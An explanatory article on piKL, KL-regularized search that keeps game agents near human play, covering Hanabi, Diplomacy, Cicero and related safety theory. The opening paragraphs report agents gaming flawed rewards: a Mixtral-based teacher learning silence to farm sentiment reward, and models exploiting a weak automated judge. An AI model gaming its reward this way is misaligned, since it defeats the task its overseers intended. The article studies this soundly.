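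Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with the language model Mixtral. An agent playing a teacher received reward when a simulated student's replies had positive sentiment, and it could diverge from Mixtral by at most 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Starting the silence used much of the permitted divergence, but continuing it used little. With 10 nats, the agent moved toward the same behaviour with moderate success. An automated judge preferred the original model's conversations to the 10-nat agent's about 85% of the time. The experiment showed how an agent can amplify a simple behaviour that would be rare in people, but it did not test the theorem itself, because Mixtral is not an ideal imitator.

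piKL penalizes divergence on each move separately, but small divergences add up over a game. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses a standard result, Pinsker's inequality, to show that the frequency of any given behaviour can change by at most √(KL/2), where KL is the total divergence. A total of 0.02 nats limits the change to 10 percentage points. Above 2 nats, the inequality gives no useful limit, and the first piKL theorem allows 10 nats on a single turn at λ = 0.1.

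Later work on language models supports the concern about flawed rewards. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained to please a weak automated judge exploited its errors to a similar degree with no penalty and at all four penalty weights tried. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) discusses a more extreme failure, where a flawed reward grows without limit while the divergence stays small. That failure requires rewards with no upper bound, so it cannot happen in these games.

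Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator as the anchor. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any model of the person that is still plausible, and asks for help when the models disagree. Staying close to this anchor would guarantee staying close to the person, but nobody yet knows how to compute it efficiently. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, drop the penalty and have the agent hand control to a trusted mentor when it is no longer confident of high rewards. They prove that the agent's own optimization is never the first to trigger certain events that can be described simply. This proof, too, is for an idealized agent that no computer could run exactly.

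The most worrying assumptions fit board games poorly, because the designers want the agent to maximize the final score and the rules fix the available moves. In Diplomacy, the search also considers only 30 likely actions per player, so it cannot choose a very improbable one. But the imitation network still differs from the people it imitates, and this gap can combine with errors in the estimated values. If the network gives a bad move a 1% chance and the value network overrates it by 0.5, a penalty of λ = 0.1 lets the search raise the move's probability to about 60%. At λ = 0.001, an error of only 0.01 multiplies a move's odds by about 22,000. The accuracy tests do not measure how often this happens in play, because they use positions that people reached, and the agent's own moves may lead to positions that people rarely see.

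## Modelling people and playing well with them

Playing well with people takes more than predicting what they will do. In the earlier left–right game, suppose a person chooses left 80% of the time. An agent that also chooses left 80% of the time matches the person in 68% of rounds, while one that always chooses left matches in 80%. The second agent plays a best response, the policy that scores highest against a given model of the other players. But a best response can exploit the model's errors as easily as its accurate predictions, so the work that followed piKL looked for policies that are close to a best response but stay near human play.

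### Regularized search in Hanabi

For Hanabi, Jacob and colleagues combined the penalty with SPARTA, a search method that Lerer and others had published in 2020. The combination, piKL-SPARTA, chooses a move in three steps:

1. The agent cannot see its own cards, so it samples hands that it might hold, given the game so far.
2. For each legal action, it simulates the rest of the game with both players following the imitation policy, and averages the final scores to get Q(a).
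3. It applies the piKL formula to these values, with the imitation policy as the anchor. Ordinary SPARTA takes the action with the highest Q.

The original SPARTA works out the possible hands exactly, by ruling out any hand for which the partner would have acted differently. This fails with people, who sometimes do things the policy never would, which rules out every hand. Jacob and colleagues instead trained a network to estimate the hand. Their λ values are larger than in Diplomacy because Hanabi scores go up to 25.

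They measured accuracy on human games and strength in 4,000 games between two copies of the agent:

| Agent | Accuracy | Score, sampling moves | Score, most probable move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy | 63.6% | 8.81 | 19.72 |
| piKL-SPARTA, λ = 10 | about the same | 15.23 | 21.98 |
| piKL-SPARTA, λ = 2 | 62.4% | 21.63 | 22.93 |
| piKL-SPARTA, λ = 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.11 | 23.72 |
| SPARTA (no penalty) | 25.3% | 20.23 | 19.98 |

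Much of the imitation policy's weakness came from sampling its moves. A team that loses its third life scores zero, so a few unlikely blunders can ruin a game. Always taking the most probable move raised the score to 19.72 without any search, and searching at λ = 10 then added only 2.3 points.

The penalty also helped the two agents coordinate. Each agent searches assuming that its partner follows the imitation policy. Without the penalty, the pair scored 22.78 when only one player searched (taking the most probable moves), but 19.98 when both did, because the assumption was then false. At λ = 0.5, adding a second searcher raised the score from 23.07 to 23.72, because both players stayed close enough to the imitation policy for the assumption to be roughly right.

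### Hanabi with human partners

These agents played only with copies of themselves. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu and colleagues built an agent for human partners, piKL3, in three steps:

1. **Model people of different skill.** They generated 250,000 games with piKL search, in which each player had a λ of around 1, 2, 5 or 10. They then trained a network to imitate these players, with the level of λ as an input. Paired with itself, the network scored from 21.81 at the highest λ to 22.66 at the lowest, compared with 19.72 for plain imitation.
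2. **Train a best response to this model.** An unrestricted learner may find odd moves that happen to make its fixed partner play slightly better but would confuse a person. A light penalty (λ = 0.1) for leaving the human imitation policy discourages such moves and breaks ties in favour of human habits.
3. **Search during play.** People create positions that the agent never met in training, where its network may choose terrible moves. A few simulated moves usually expose these. The search uses the best response from step 2 as its anchor, with λ = 2, so it overrides that policy mainly when the difference in value is large.

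The comparison agent, BR-BC, was trained without a penalty as a best response to a plain imitation model. It scored 23.19 with its training partner, which Hu and colleagues thought suspiciously high for such a weak partner.

In the first experiment, 56 people each played one game with BR-BC, one with piKL3 and one with a human expert, in random order. Random usernames and artificial delays helped to hide which partners were machines. The average scores were as follows:

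| Players (number) | With a human expert | With BR-BC | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (56) | 14.54 ± 1.47 | 16.73 ± 1.27 | 17.18 ± 1.28 |
| Newcomers (2) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

Both agents did better than human experts with this mixed group, though piKL3's lead is only about 1.4 standard errors, assuming independent errors. Experts did best with one another, probably because they share well-known conventions. The experiment does not show which of the two agents is better. piKL3 scored 0.45 points higher than BR-BC, but about four-fifths of that lead comes from the two newcomers.

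Hu and colleagues then had experts play up to 20 games each, alternating between the two agents and knowing which one they were playing with. The experts averaged 22.23 points with piKL3 and got perfect scores in 31.9% of games, compared with 21.21 points and 22.5% with BR-BC. The reported p-values for these differences, 0.097 and 0.058, match one-sided tests, and two-sided values would be about twice as large. The evidence that piKL3 does better than an ordinary best response is therefore suggestive at most. Hu and colleagues lacked the resources to test the three steps separately, so the experiments do not show how much the penalty contributed.

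### Different values of λ for the agent and everyone else

Diplomacy raises the same problem with six other players, some of them opponents. piKL-hedge uses one λ for everyone, so an agent that plays mainly for score must also model people as doing the same.

In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin and colleagues used distributional lambda piKL (DiL-piKL) to separate the agent's λ from the other players'. The paper's contributions note lists Lerer as a primary contributor to the method, along with Jacob, Farina and Brown. In each simulated round, every player draws a λ from a shared distribution and applies the piKL-hedge update with that value, so some mostly follow human habits and others mostly pursue score. The agent then chooses its real move with a fixed low λ, but the other players in the simulation treat it as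 if its λ also came from the shared distribution.

Different choices lead to different kinds of play:

| λ assumed for the other players | λ for the agent's own move | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | Very high | Imitation |
| Very high | Near zero | Best response to imitation |
| Near zero | Near zero | Approximate equilibrium without human data in the objective |
| A mixture of high and low | Low | Strong play against a varied, human-like population |

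The left–right game shows why a mixture can help. When both players have λ = 0.1, there is an equilibrium in which both choose right, against the human convention. Suppose instead that each player is equally likely to be a pure imitator, who chooses left 80% of the time, or to have λ = 0.1. Even if all the λ = 0.1 players chose right, a partner would still choose left 40% of the time. Together with the anchor, that is enough to move the λ = 0.1 players toward left, and in the only equilibrium they choose left more than 99.9% of the time.

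In Diplomacy, the agents drew λ from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 with equal probability and played their own moves at 0.0001. They used higher values on the first turn to make their openings varied and more like human ones.

### Bringing the human model into self-play

DiL-piKL looks only one turn ahead, so it relies on a network to estimate the value of the resulting positions. Bakhtin and colleagues trained this network with a self-play version of the method, RL-DiL-piKL. It starts from networks trained on human games and repeats four steps:

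1. A policy network proposes likely actions for each player.
2. DiL-piKL computes policies for the turn, always using the original human imitation policy as the anchor.
3. The program plays a move chosen with a random λ from the distribution, so training covers positions from both human-like and stronger play.
4. The networks learn to predict the search's policies and values.

The resulting values estimate how the game will turn out if competent, human-like players continue it. This matters in positions that a player can hold only with accurate defence. A network whose values were based on the imitation policy's play, including its blunders, would rate those positions as lost. Using DiL-piKL instead of ordinary Hedge barely improved the search with networks trained only on human games, but improved it greatly with networks trained by RL-DiL-piKL.

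Bakhtin and colleagues trained two agents, Diplodocus-Low with λ values of 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High with 0.01 and 0.1. Against a pool of other programs, the agents scored 29% and 28%, compared with 18% for BRBot, an approximate best response to imitation, and 13% for DORA, the agent trained without human data. But five of the eight programs in the pool also used DiL-piKL, which may have favoured the Diplodocus agents.

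### The Diplodocus tournament

The test against people was a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants. Each game had six people and one agent, and all players were anonymous. The people knew that one player was a machine but not which one. Each of the four agents played 50 games:

| Player | Elo rank | Elo | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 181 | 27% ± 4 |
| Best-ranked human | 2 | 162 | 25% ± 6 |
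| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 152 | 26% ± 4 |
| BRBot | 6 | 119 | 23% ± 4 |
| DORA | 32 | −20 | 13% ± 3 |

The ranking covers the 43 participants, human and machine, who played at least five games. The Elo ratings adjust for the strength of opponents and for the country each player received. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the error margins are too wide to prove that Diplodocus outplays the best people or BRBot. They conclude that Diplodocus plays at least as well as the experts in this group. A contractor also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early.

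Diplodocus-High's lead over DORA is about 2.8 standard errors, but its lead over BRBot is only about 0.7. Much like the Hanabi experiments, the tournament therefore gives good evidence for using human data but little evidence that DiL-piKL is better than a simpler best response.

Three expert players also reviewed seven games by each agent without knowing which agent was which. All three chose one of the Diplodocus agents as the strongest, the most human-like and the one they would most like to cooperate with. They disagreed about which one. One expert called Diplodocus-Low "exceptional", while another found it very weak. Each expert saw different games, which may explain some of the disagreement.

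One expert chose Diplodocus-High as the most human-like agent but least wanted to work with it, because it seemed to care only about itself. The experts criticized BRBot for offering support almost at random. One expert observed that it signalled friendship to everyone at once, which gave the other players no information. This fault is to be expected in an agent that has learned what works on a model of people rather than on people themselves.

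### piKL in Cicero

Cicero extended this approach to Diplomacy with private messages. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, introduced Cicero in *Science* in December 2022, and Lerer was one of the four corresponding authors. The paper describes a planning module that chooses the moves and a language model that writes messages to fit the plan.

The messages enter the planning through the anchor policy. For each other player, Cicero predicts what people would do after the conversation it has had with that player, then runs DiL-piKL for the two of them. It makes these predictions pair by pair because a player under attack, for example, has not seen the messages in which two others planned the attack. Cicero then combines the predictions and chooses the action a with the highest value of

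u(a) + λ · log τ(a),

where u(a) is the expected score against the predicted moves and τ(a) is the action's probability under its own dialogue-based anchor. It sets λ to 0.003 here, lower than for its predictions of others. Conversation therefore affects what Cicero expects from people more than it constrains what Cicero does.

The penalty also lets Cicero handle lies without a separate lie detector. A promise makes the promised move more likely under the anchor, but the search lowers that probability if breaking the promise would benefit the player who made it. In one example, Cicero, playing France, proposed a truce to England. When England agreed, Cicero put the chance of an English retreat at 85% and began to withdraw. When England instead demanded that Cicero also vacate two territories, Cicero moved its fleet back but kept its armies in place, because leaving would have exposed it to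 attack.

In 40 anonymous online games, Cicero averaged a score of 25.8%, more than double its human opponents' 12.4%, and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

### How much came from cooperation?

That result does not show whether Cicero won through negotiation or through better moves. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested this in two ways in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. First, they ran 180 games among seven copies of Cicero, three of which could send messages. These sent either normal messages, only the messages about game actions, or random messages from old games. The best condition gained only 0.2 supply centres over random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. Messages therefore added little among copies of Cicero, although these games did not measure how much they help with people.

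Next, they ran 24 games with two to four people in each and Cicero in all the other seats. Cicero won 20, but it held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 even if all players had been equally strong. It also held more centres on average than people did with each of the seven countries.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also had people enter their planned moves before negotiating. They counted an attempt at persuasion as successful if the recipient adopted a suggested move that had not been in the original plan. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, and Cicero in 10.9%. Cicero broke fewer of its commitments to people than people did to one another, yet people suspected 14.4% of its messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from humans. However, only about half of the broken commitments that the detection software flagged were real.

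Cicero's weaker persuasion may partly reflect distrust of machines. Players knew that Cicero was in the game and became fairly good at recognizing it. They also marked about 5.3% of their messages to Cicero as lies, compared with 2.0% of their messages to other people. The results support the view that Cicero won mainly through planning. But planning in Diplomacy includes working out whom to support and when, so it overlaps with cooperation.

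### Later agents

piKL has also served as a teacher for language models. Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *DipLLM*, had an imitation agent play no-press games and used piKL-hedge to evaluate its options. They then fine-tuned a language model to approximate the piKL policy one unit at a time. Each order depends on the orders already chosen, so the probabilities multiply to give the probability of the full set.

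In games among several programs, DipLLM scored 23.0% and Cicero 20.8%. Xu and colleagues estimate that DipLLM needed 1.5% as much training data as Cicero, although they inferred Cicero's figure from its use of computer chips. Most of DipLLM's strength came from the piKL training. Against six copies of the imitation agent, it scored 9.9% before fine-tuning and 29.4% after.

The comparison excluded messages and, in the main test, search, so this was not the version of Cicero that had negotiated with people. DipLLM also stayed ahead in a separate test where Cicero did search. But all of DipLLM's opponents were programs, so the results show progress in playing strength but not in cooperation with people.

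### When people know who the machine is

Diplodocus and Cicero both played anonymously, and their planning depends on it. Noam Brown explained this on the forum LessWrong, in response to criticism of a video in which a person knowingly played six copies of Cicero and won. He wrote that the team had designed Cicero for a large pool of anonymous players, where people must assume that anyone might retaliate. The agent therefore benefits from a reputation for retaliation without having to earn it.

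The shared λ distribution builds in this assumption. The agent plans as if others think it might be a player of any type, although it plays with a low λ. Brown wrote that if everyone knows which player is the machine, the simulation should have them expect the λ it uses. The agent would then choose more randomly and be harder to exploit.

If the agent in the earlier example, with one unit guarding two centres, expects people to attack the first 60% of the time, a low λ will make it guard the first nearly always. An opponent who doesn't recognize the agent may still attack the first out of habit, but one who does can take the second nearly every time. An agent that expected to be recognized would have to guard each centre some of the time.

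Changing the distribution would not make the agent account for reputation. DiL-piKL plans one turn at a time, and Cicero did not model how its messages would affect its relationships over the rest of the game. Bakhtin and colleagues kept the Diplodocus tournament anonymous partly so that people would not band together against the machine. They acknowledged that anonymity also removed an important part of Diplomacy, which is knowing how particular players behave and deciding whom to trust.
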